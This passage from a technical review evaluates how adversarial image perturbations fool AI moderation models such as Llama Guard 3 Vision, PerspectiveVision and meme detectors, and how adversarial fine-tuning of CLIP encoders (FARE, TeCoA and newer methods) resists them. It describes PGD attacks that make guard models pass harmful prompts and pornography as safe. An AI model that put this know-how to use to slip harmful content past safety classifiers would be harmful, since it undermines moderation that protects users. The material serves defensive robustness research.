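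Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and a sensitivity of 400 before fine-tuning (these numbers are invented). A perturbation of 0.005 is then enough to change its label. If fine-tuning raises the margin to 8 and the sensitivity to 500, the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.016, which exceeds UnsafeBench's budget. If the margin rises to 8 but the sensitivity rises to 1,600, the attacker still needs only 0.005, even though the model is much more confident.

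Results for the conventional classifiers suggest that ordinary training on clean images often fails to improve this ratio. NudeNet, Q16 and MultiHeaded were all trained on labelled clean images, yet PGD left each of them with less than 1% of its correct labels.

PerspectiveVision probably shares another weakness with zero-shot LLaVA. The standard way of training LLaVA leaves its CLIP image encoder frozen. If Qu and colleagues did the same, both versions get identical features from an image. A perturbation that made a violent picture's features resemble those of a harmless one would then probably fool both. Fine-tuning can change how the language model uses the features, but it can't restore information the encoder has lost.

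Both explanations could be partly right. Attacking the two versions on the same images would show how much each explanation accounts for, provided the attack ran for thousands of steps and its target matched the way each model answers.

The form of the training may matter as well. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, report that their method of fine-tuning withstands adversarial attacks better than standard fine-tuning does. An earlier version of that paper, *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (2025), describes two stages. The first fine-tunes the model with LoRA to label memes as hateful or benign. The second freezes the model and trains a small network on top of it, which turns each meme into a vector $g$. For every meme, the training procedure looks up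 a similar meme with the same label, $g^+$, and a similar one with the opposite label, $g^-$. The loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(g,\,g^+)}}{e^{\cos(g,\,g^+)} + e^{\cos(g,\,g^-)}}$$

If the two similarities are 0.8 and 0.7 (again, invented), the loss is 0.64. After training moves them to 0.9 and −0.2, the loss is 0.29. Training therefore separates memes that look alike but have different labels, which are presumably the easiest to confuse with a small perturbation. The loss also compares each meme with its neighbours, so multiplying all the vectors by four would not help. However, the robustness comparison covers only two fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how either compares with an untuned one.

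### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Llama Guard 3 Vision begins its reply with "safe" or "unsafe", so an attacker has a much clearer target than with PerspectiveVision's format. Chi and colleagues attacked the model on 100 harmful conversations that included an image. They had full access to the weights and used up to 100 steps of PGD to change the pixels so that a "safe" verdict was more likely. They tested the model's classification of both users' prompts and an assistant's replies.

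| Largest change to any pixel value | Harmful prompts passed as safe | Harmful replies passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 (no limit) | 82% | 27% |

The model caught 79 of the 100 harmful prompts when the images were clean, and 30 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Its conditional robust accuracy on harmful prompts was about 0.38, far below PerspectiveVision's 0.926 under PGD. But the attack's pixel-change budget was about three times UnsafeBench's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. With only 100 conversations, the 30% detection rate under attack could also be off by about nine points either way.

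Chi and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned guard model can be easy to fool. They didn't attack the untuned Llama 3.2 Vision model, so their result doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the guard model more or less robust.

A better attack might have done even more damage. PGD's step size was 0.1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, each step was about three times the smallest budget, so at that budget a pixel value could only jump from one edge of its allowed range to the other. PGD normally outperforms FGSM by making finer adjustments than this.

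The success rate stops at 82% even when the attacker can change the pixels without limit, which amounts to replacing the picture with any other, because the prompts also contain text that this attack leaves alone. If the text is a plainly harmful request, no picture will make it safe. Llama Guard 3 Vision's training data included such cases, in the form of text-only examples paired with dummy images.

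The search may also have stalled. Raising the limit from 128/255 to 255/255 didn't fool the model on any more prompts, which is a common sign of a weak attack. The published figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Even if the first is correct, it wouldn't mean any protection for a service that moderates images without text, because the model there has only the picture to judge.

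Judging the assistant's reply is more robust for a similar reason. The model reads the reply as well as the prompt, and the attacker can alter only the picture. Chi and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the reply and largely ignores attacks on the prompt. They call this encouraging, though the share of harmful replies that passed as safe still rose from 6% to 22% at the smallest attack budget. The test was harsh in that the attack used the text of the harmful reply, which a real attacker might never see because the service would have blocked it.

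Chi and colleagues recommend checking both prompts and replies. If a service blocks a conversation whenever either check flags it, an altered image has to get past both. With this attack, at most 22 of the 100 conversations could do so at a budget of 8/255. An ordinary image moderator can't use this defence, because it has no reply to check.

The researchers tested only whether harmful content would pass as safe, and saw little reason for an attacker to get safe content flagged as harmful. Shi, Yin and colleagues found in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026) that attackers can make fine-tuned guard models reject harmless images in roughly 80% of cases.

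### Detectors of hateful memes

*Rainbow Noise* (Tong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) directly compares fine-tuned detectors of hateful memes with a general model, although with much weaker perturbations. It uses PrideMM, a set of 5,063 memes about the LGBTQ+ movement. The two detectors, MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2, keep a pretrained model frozen and train small modules on top of it. Both learned from clean memes only. The general model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

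The researchers altered the images in three ways and left the captions unchanged. The first was a set of 15 standard corruptions, including noise and blur. The second was AugMix, which randomly chains and blends several simple image changes. The third was a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern computed to mislead a model on many different images.

| Accuracy | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | GPT-4.1 |
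|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.744 | 0.757 | 0.738 |
| Corruptions | 0.724 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| AugMix | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.748 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.744 |

The fine-tuned detectors had a small lead over GPT-4.1 on clean images but lost it when the images were corrupted. Their accuracy fell by only about two points, or 20 of the 1,003 test memes, but there is no evidence here that fine-tuning on clean images made them more robust. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose slightly with each corruption, and Tong and colleagues suggest that the distortions may help it focus on more general features. Its largest gain was one point, about ten memes, so chance is a simpler explanation.

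The universal perturbation did not reduce any model's accuracy. This is weak evidence about their resistance to PGD, which gives an attacker far more freedom by computing a new pattern for each image instead of using the same one for all of them.

Tong and colleagues also report a measure called absolute robustness, which is above 0.999 for every model and makes the losses look negligible. The formula seems to be designed for accuracy in percent, so applying it to fractions shrinks every loss a hundredfold. MemeCLIP's score of 0.9997 under corruption should be about 0.98.

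An older study, *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023), found larger losses from simple changes. It tested nine alterations that people with little technical skill could make, such as blurring the caption, adding black and white specks, or hiding the word "LOVE" in tiny type in the picture. Some of these lowered the macro-F1 of fine-tuned detectors by as much as 10%.

The results may differ mainly because the detectors got the captions in different ways. Aggarwal and colleagues extracted the captions from the pictures with text-recognition software, so damage to the image could also corrupt the text. In *Rainbow Noise*, the detectors received a clean copy of the caption even when the picture was damaged. Such detectors depend heavily on text. MemeCLIP's accuracy was 0.589 with the caption alone and 0.485, about what guessing would give, with the picture alone. A platform usually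 receives a meme as a single image file, so Aggarwal and colleagues' test is more realistic in this respect.

### Images unlike the training data

Any robustness that comes from wider margins should be greatest on images that resemble the training data. A fine-tuned model may misclassify other images even without an attack. Mei and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on meme datasets in the standard way. Averaged over six datasets, accuracy rose from 58.2% without fine-tuning to 75.9% when the model had trained on the dataset being tested, but fell slightly to 57.5% when it had trained on a different meme dataset.

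Overall robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, so on unfamiliar memes the fine-tuned model couldn't exceed 57.5% even if perturbations never changed its answers. The same limit affects PerspectiveVision's score of 0.912 on unseen AI-generated images, because its F1 on that whole dataset was only 0.675. It may miss many of the unsafe images in that dataset even without any perturbation.

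## What does training on perturbed images gain, and what does it cost?

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model on images altered to be as hard as possible for it. A strong attack leaves CLIP with almost no correct answers, but this training can raise its accuracy under attack to 40% or more, even on kinds of image that the training didn't cover. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 6 to 19 points, though the loss can be much smaller. In a test on sexual images, one robust version of CLIP was about as accurate as the original on unaltered images, and it still caught three quarters of unsafe images under attack.

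### One training step

The method combines two searches that work against each other:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner search is for the attacker's worst perturbation of each image within the budget. The outer search is for weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss over the training images low under those perturbations.

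In practice, training alternates between perturbing the images and adjusting the weights. For each batch of clean images, the program holds the weights fixed and runs a few steps of PGD to find a perturbation of each image that raises the loss. It then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the updated model is vulnerable to different ones.

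The street-fight photograph from the first section has cosine similarities of 0.21 to the "safe" label and 0.23 to the "unsafe" one. At a temperature of 100, the loss for the correct label, "unsafe", is 0.13. If PGD moves the similarities to 0.24 and 0.20, the loss rises to 4.02. If the weight update then brings both similarities to 0.22 for the same perturbed photograph, the loss falls to 0.69. The model now gives the two labels equal probability instead of strongly favoring the wrong one, and later updates can improve on that.

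Each PGD step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so training with ten of them takes roughly eleven times as much compute per image. The total is still small because fine-tuning needs far fewer images than pretraining. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain it.

### TeCoA and FARE

Most later methods build on one of two designs, which differ in the loss.

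Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ to match each perturbed image with the text for its class. If $\psi(t_k)$ is the vector of the text for class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta), \psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta), \psi(t_k))\big)}$$

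TeCoA applies the usual zero-shot classification loss, without the temperature, to perturbed images. The review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) says that standard adversarial training ruins CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between image and text vectors, and that TeCoA's use of text was meant to preserve it. Mao and colleagues report that TeCoA improved robust accuracy over CLIP by an average of more than 31 points on ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

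Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its training uses only the texts of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the encoder's response to other concepts, such as "unsafe". The cosine also ignores vector length, so training can change the lengths freely, which disrupts models such as LLaVA that use the full vector.

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), avoids both problems by leaving out labels and texts altogether. It compares the perturbed image's vector with the vector that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gave the clean image:

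$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

A low loss means that the new encoder's output changes little under attack and stays close to the original CLIP encoder's output. The new encoder can therefore replace the original in a generative model without retraining the language model.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a clean image's similarity to any text can change. If $d$ is the distance between the image's old and new vectors and $\ell$ is the length of the longer one, the cosine changes by at most $2d/\ell$. With a length of 10 and a distance of 0.5 (invented numbers), no cosine can move by more than 0.1. This explains why FARE tends to preserve accuracy, but it guarantees little when two labels have nearly equal similarities. In the street-fight example, the similarities differ by only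 0.02 and both can move, so at a length of 10 the distance would have to stay below 0.05 to rule out a changed label.

### Accuracy before and after

Schlarmann and colleagues applied both methods to the large version of CLIP that LLaVA uses, training on ImageNet at two budgets. They then tested the encoders on ImageNet and on 13 datasets not used in training, including cars, flowers, textures and satellite images. The scores are percentages, and those under attack are calculated over all test images.

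| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | Other 13, clean | Other 13, attacked at 2/255 | Other 13, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA improved clean accuracy on ImageNet, whose labels it had trained on, but lost 13 to 19 points on other datasets. Anyone who looked only at the training dataset would have missed this loss. FARE lost 6 points at the smaller training budget and 12 at the larger one.

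Accuracy fell much more than average on some types of images. On satellite images, the accuracy of FARE trained at 2/255 fell from 62.6% to 25.4% without any attack. On one set of everyday objects, its accuracy rose slightly.

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers perturb a share $a$ of all images at 2/255. CLIP then classifies $73.1(1-a)$ percent correctly, and FARE trained at 2/255 classifies $67.0(1-a) + 43.1a$ percent correctly. FARE is more accurate overall once $a$ exceeds about 12%. Few services would see that many perturbed uploads, but the calculation weights all errors equally, and a moderation service may care far more about deliberately disguised images.

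The two-label tumour dataset, one of the 13, also makes the robust encoders look better than they are. FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on clean samples and 50.2% under attack at either budget, which is what a classifier gets by giving every sample the same label. Without that dataset, its average at 4/255 drops from 32.4% to 30.9%. The effect on the average is small, but a two-label moderation test could overstate robustness in the same way, and only the clean accuracy would reveal it.

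### A robust encoder inside LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5, without changing the rest of the model, to test whether the protection carries over to generative models.

| LLaVA's encoder | Training budget | General questions, clean | General questions, attacked at 2/255 | Questions about text, clean | Questions about text, attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
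| CLIP | none | 74.5 | 2.9 | 37.1 | 0.5 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 12.1 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 31.9 | 14.7 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.8 |

With FARE at the smaller training budget, LLaVA lost less than three points on general questions but more on questions about text in the image. At the larger budget, it lost about a quarter of its score on the text questions. This would be a serious drawback for moderating memes, where the caption often carries the harmful meaning.

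LLaVA also became less reliable at telling whether a picture contains an object, which is close to what a moderator asks about weapons or symbols. Its F1 on these yes-or-no questions fell from 84.5 to 80.8 with FARE trained at 2/255, and to 76.3 at 4/255.

The protection was strongest against attempts to force a particular reply. The 10,000-step attack had always made the ordinary LLaVA write a chosen sentence, but at 2/255 it never succeeded against any of the robust encoders. At 4/255 it succeeded three times against FARE trained at 2/255, and never against the versions trained at 4/255. A moderation model's robustness would likely fall between this result and those for open questions.

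Replacing the encoder also protects against images prepared in advance to fool ordinary CLIP. Photographs altered to fool OpenFlamingo cut the ordinary LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, but with FARE trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.9 on them, about the same as the ordinary model on clean photographs. Schlarmann and colleagues have published their encoders, so an attacker who knows that a service uses one can compute new perturbations against it. The scores in the table are therefore the better guide for such a service.

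PerspectiveVision would be an obvious candidate for the same change, since it is a fine-tuned LLaVA. The replacement encoder would have to start from the exact CLIP encoder that PerspectiveVision uses, and someone would have to check that the model still applies the policy correctly after the swap.

### Newer methods

Work since then has mainly tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy or to make the training perturbations more useful.

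QT-AFT, the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adds captions to FARE. A vision-language model first describes every ImageNet picture in about 50 words. For a perturbed image $x'_i$ with caption $t_i$, the loss is

$$L_i = \lVert \phi(x'_i) - \phi_0(x_i) \rVert_2^2 - \lambda \log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x'_i), \psi(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x'_i), \psi(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The left term is FARE's. The right term, weighted by $\lambda = 10$, is large when the image no longer matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. Here $\tau$ divides the similarity instead of multiplying it. The perturbations therefore attack everything the caption mentions, such as colours and surroundings, and training makes the encoder preserve those details.

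Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered average robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%. On a dataset of textures, whose classes have names like "striped", removing nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%. These results suggest that captions for moderation should describe whatever makes an image unsafe, including details that a general model may leave out.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found a related problem with TeCoA's perturbations. On images of six kinds of animal, perturbations computed against "A photo of a {label}" always lowered the similarity to that text, but only 64.8% of them lowered the similarity to richer descriptions of the same animal. Their method, SAFT, has a language model write several descriptions of each class, keeps the five closest in meaning to the class name, and computes each perturbation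 against their average. This could suit moderation, where operators word their labels in many ways.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data instead. Its method, AdvFLYP, uses a million captioned web images and CLIP's original training objective, plus terms that keep the fine-tuned encoder close to the original.

All three studies also trained their own versions of FARE. The table gives average accuracy on datasets outside the training data.

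| Method | Budget and attack | Clean, FARE | Clean, new method | Attacked, FARE | Attacked, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-AFT | 4/255, AutoAttack | 50.3 | 51.6 | 22.4 | 25.8 |
| SAFT | 1/255, PGD | 58.7 | 55.3 | 17.9 | 35.4 |
| AdvFLYP | 1/255, AutoAttack | 59.5 | 55.8 | 21.0 | 37.7 |

The rows use different encoders and datasets, so only comparisons within a row are fair. QT-AFT improved slightly on both measures, while SAFT and AdvFLYP gained much more robustness but lost three to four points of clean accuracy. In Xing and colleagues' tests, the original CLIP scored 62.0% on clean images, so AdvFLYP's total loss was about six points.

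QT-AFT's advantage is less clear on the larger CLIP encoder, where its robust accuracy averaged 24.7%, compared with 25.5% for FARE. The tumour dataset accounts for the whole deficit. FARE again behaved like a classifier that gives every image the same answer, scoring 48.0% there with and without an attack, while QT-AFT scored 60.7% on clean images and 28.4% under attack. On the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT's robust accuracy averaged 24.3% and FARE's 23.5%.

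FARE's score depends considerably on who trained it. At a budget of 1/255, Schlarmann and colleagues found it only slightly less robust than TeCoA. Zhang and colleagues measured a gap of 8 points, and Xing and colleagues measured 11. Part of the newer methods' lead over FARE may therefore come from the settings used to train FARE for the comparison.

SAFT's robustness also needs a closer look because its loss builds on TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that uses the class text to guide which parts of an image the encoder relies on. When Xing and colleagues retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet, it scored 37.9% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. A gap that large usually means that PGD is relying on misleading gradients. Zhang and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on a smaller dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, and measured 28.9% under AutoAttack. SAFT scored 30.1% in the same test, so its lead over TGA-ZSR shrank from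 3.9 points under PGD to 1.2 under AutoAttack. The improvement may be real, but it is small under the stronger attack.

R-Adapt, from Nie and colleagues, avoids most of the retraining. They replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder one by one with those of a FARE encoder, starting from the input. Replacing the first layer alone raised robust accuracy on one object dataset from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the next attention module raised it to 80.7%. (These figures may be relative to the full FARE encoder, since *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports only 35.8% for a smaller FARE encoder on the same dataset and perturbation budget.) Replacing the deeper layers added little robustness and lowered both clean and robust accuracy on a flower dataset outside the training data.

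The first layer of the FARE encoder had come to strengthen broad shapes and suppress fine detail, where much of an adversarial perturbation lies. The first attention module now produced nearly the same output for every image. The module's output for a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to its output for other images, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

R-Adapt imitates both changes while leaving CLIP's weights frozen. It blurs the input slightly and inserts a fixed pattern into the first attention module. The pattern can come from a plain white image, from an existing robust encoder, or from training on about 2,000 perturbed images. With the trained pattern, Nie and colleagues report 10.8% higher clean accuracy and 4.4% higher robust accuracy than FARE, averaged over 16 datasets, with 640 times fewer training images. Unlike JPEG compression, a fixed blur doesn't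 hide the gradient, so an attacker can compute perturbations through it. In moderation, even a slight blur could remove the detail needed to recognise a small hate symbol.

Two other methods are designed to keep the new encoder close to the original. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses the original model's predictions as a guide during training. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the text encoder's responses to limit how far each image's vector drifts.

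### Sexual images and guns

Accuracy at classifying flowers and cars is weak evidence of how well a model moderates images. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ran a more direct test by using robust encoders to detect pornography.

Their detector gives each new image the class of the stored image with the most similar vector, so it has no trained classifier. It stores 500 neutral images, 500 pornographic ones and 500 "sexy" ones that form a buffer between the two. The attack ran for 200 steps and pushed an image's vector toward those of 16 images from the target class. Its perturbation budget was 8/255, twice the training budget and about three times UnsafeBench's. The attacker had access to the encoder but not the stored images.

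| Encoder | Neutral images classified correctly, clean | Pornography caught, clean | Pornography caught, attacked | Pornography passed as neutral, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.4% | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% |
| FARE | 88.6% | 92.2% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| TeCoA | 74.2% | 79.0% | 70.4% | 8.2% |

FARE barely reduced clean accuracy here, although the same encoder lost 11 points on the 13 general datasets. Clean accuracy loss on object recognition is evidently a poor predictor of the loss on a particular moderation task. Recognising pornography may depend mostly on large shapes and skin, which a robust encoder keeps.

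TeCoA let even less pornography pass as neutral under attack, because it moved many images into the buffer class. That might suit a service that sends uncertain images to human reviewers, but TeCoA was much worse on clean images. With another encoder design, it caught 32.2% of clean pornographic images, compared with 94.8% for FARE.

Croce and colleagues also compared their detector with the LAION NSFW detector, one of the conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench, after removing the buffer class. The table shows what the two detectors' error rates would mean for a million images, 1% of them pornographic. The right-hand column covers the case where someone has perturbed every pornographic image.

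| Detector | Pornography caught, clean | Neutral images flagged, clean | Share of flags that are right, clean | Pornography caught, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION NSFW detector | 9,960 | 17,820 | 36% | 2,820 |
| Stored images, CLIP | 9,940 | 45,540 | 18% | 420 |
| Stored images, FARE | 9,840 | 77,220 | 11% | 8,280 |
| LAION detector or FARE flags it | 9,980 | 102,960 | 9% | 9,100 |

The robust detector catches nearly three times as much perturbed pornography as the LAION detector, but raises more than four times as many false alarms. Adversarial training accounts for about half of the extra false alarms, since the ordinary CLIP version also raises more false alarms than the LAION detector. The rest are probably due to the small collection of stored images, which is less than 1% of the size of the LAION detector's training set. A larger collection, or a trained classifier on top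 of the robust encoder, might reduce the false alarms.

FARE catches more pornographic images than the LAION detector once attackers perturb about 2% of them. This threshold is far lower than the 12% for general accuracy because FARE catches almost as many clean pornographic images as the LAION detector.

The attack in this comparison could have been stronger, because it used only the encoder of the LAION detector. When Croce and colleagues attacked the whole detector, the detector caught nothing. In that case, the guaranteed minimum for the combined detector falls from 9,100 images to the 8,280 that FARE catches alone. FARE's own figure might also fall if the attacker knew the stored images. An attacker can also easily make the combined detector flag harmless images, because it flags an image when either detector does. Under attack, it wrongly flagged 90.7% of neutral images.

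A similar test on photographs of guns gave even better results. FARE detected 98.0% of the clean images and 92.4% of those attacked at 8/255, compared with 99.1% and 9.9% for CLIP. But the photographs came from ImageNet's training set, which FARE was also trained on, so the result on pornography is a fairer indication of how the encoder handles unfamiliar images.

An operator would probably want to fine-tune a robust encoder on its own clean, labelled images, which could undo the protection. Croce and colleagues tried something similar, using LoRA to fine-tune on people's judgements about which pictures look alike. On pornography, accuracy under attack rose slightly, from 75.0% to 78.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 85.0%, presumably because the training had nothing to do with moderation. This suggests that robustness can survive ordinary fine-tuning. Training on real moderation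 labels might avoid the loss of clean accuracy, but might also make the model rely on more fragile details.

### Larger budgets and other changes

Robustness usually falls quickly once an attack exceeds the training budget. AdvFLYP, trained at 1/255, averaged 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. A model trained at 1/255 would offer only limited protection at UnsafeBench's budget of about 2.5/255. Training at a larger budget helps, but it also reduces clean accuracy more, as FARE's results show.

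The protection extends partly to kinds of attack not used in training. Croce and colleagues tested encoders trained on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value. They used both that kind of attack and one that instead limits the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares). The encoders had to pick which of two pictures looks more like a third. FARE, one of these encoders, scored 90.6% on clean images, 74.3% under the kind of attack used in training and 66.1% under the new kind. On a harder set of small image patches, the corresponding scores were 74.0%, 19.0% and 6.0%.

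Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on clean images, but not always. In both sets, FARE was more accurate than ordinary CLIP on clean images, by three points on the first and six on the second. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features people don't use when they compare pictures.

Blurring or resizing an image can change many pixel values by far more than 4/255, so the training gives no direct protection against either. A robust encoder might still handle blur better, because it relies less on fine detail. There is less reason to expect it to help with enlargement or warping, which move shapes around instead of adding a faint pattern. These changes did the most damage to ordinary vision-language models. An operator considering a robust encoder should test it on resized and blurred copies of its own images, as well as on perturbed ones.
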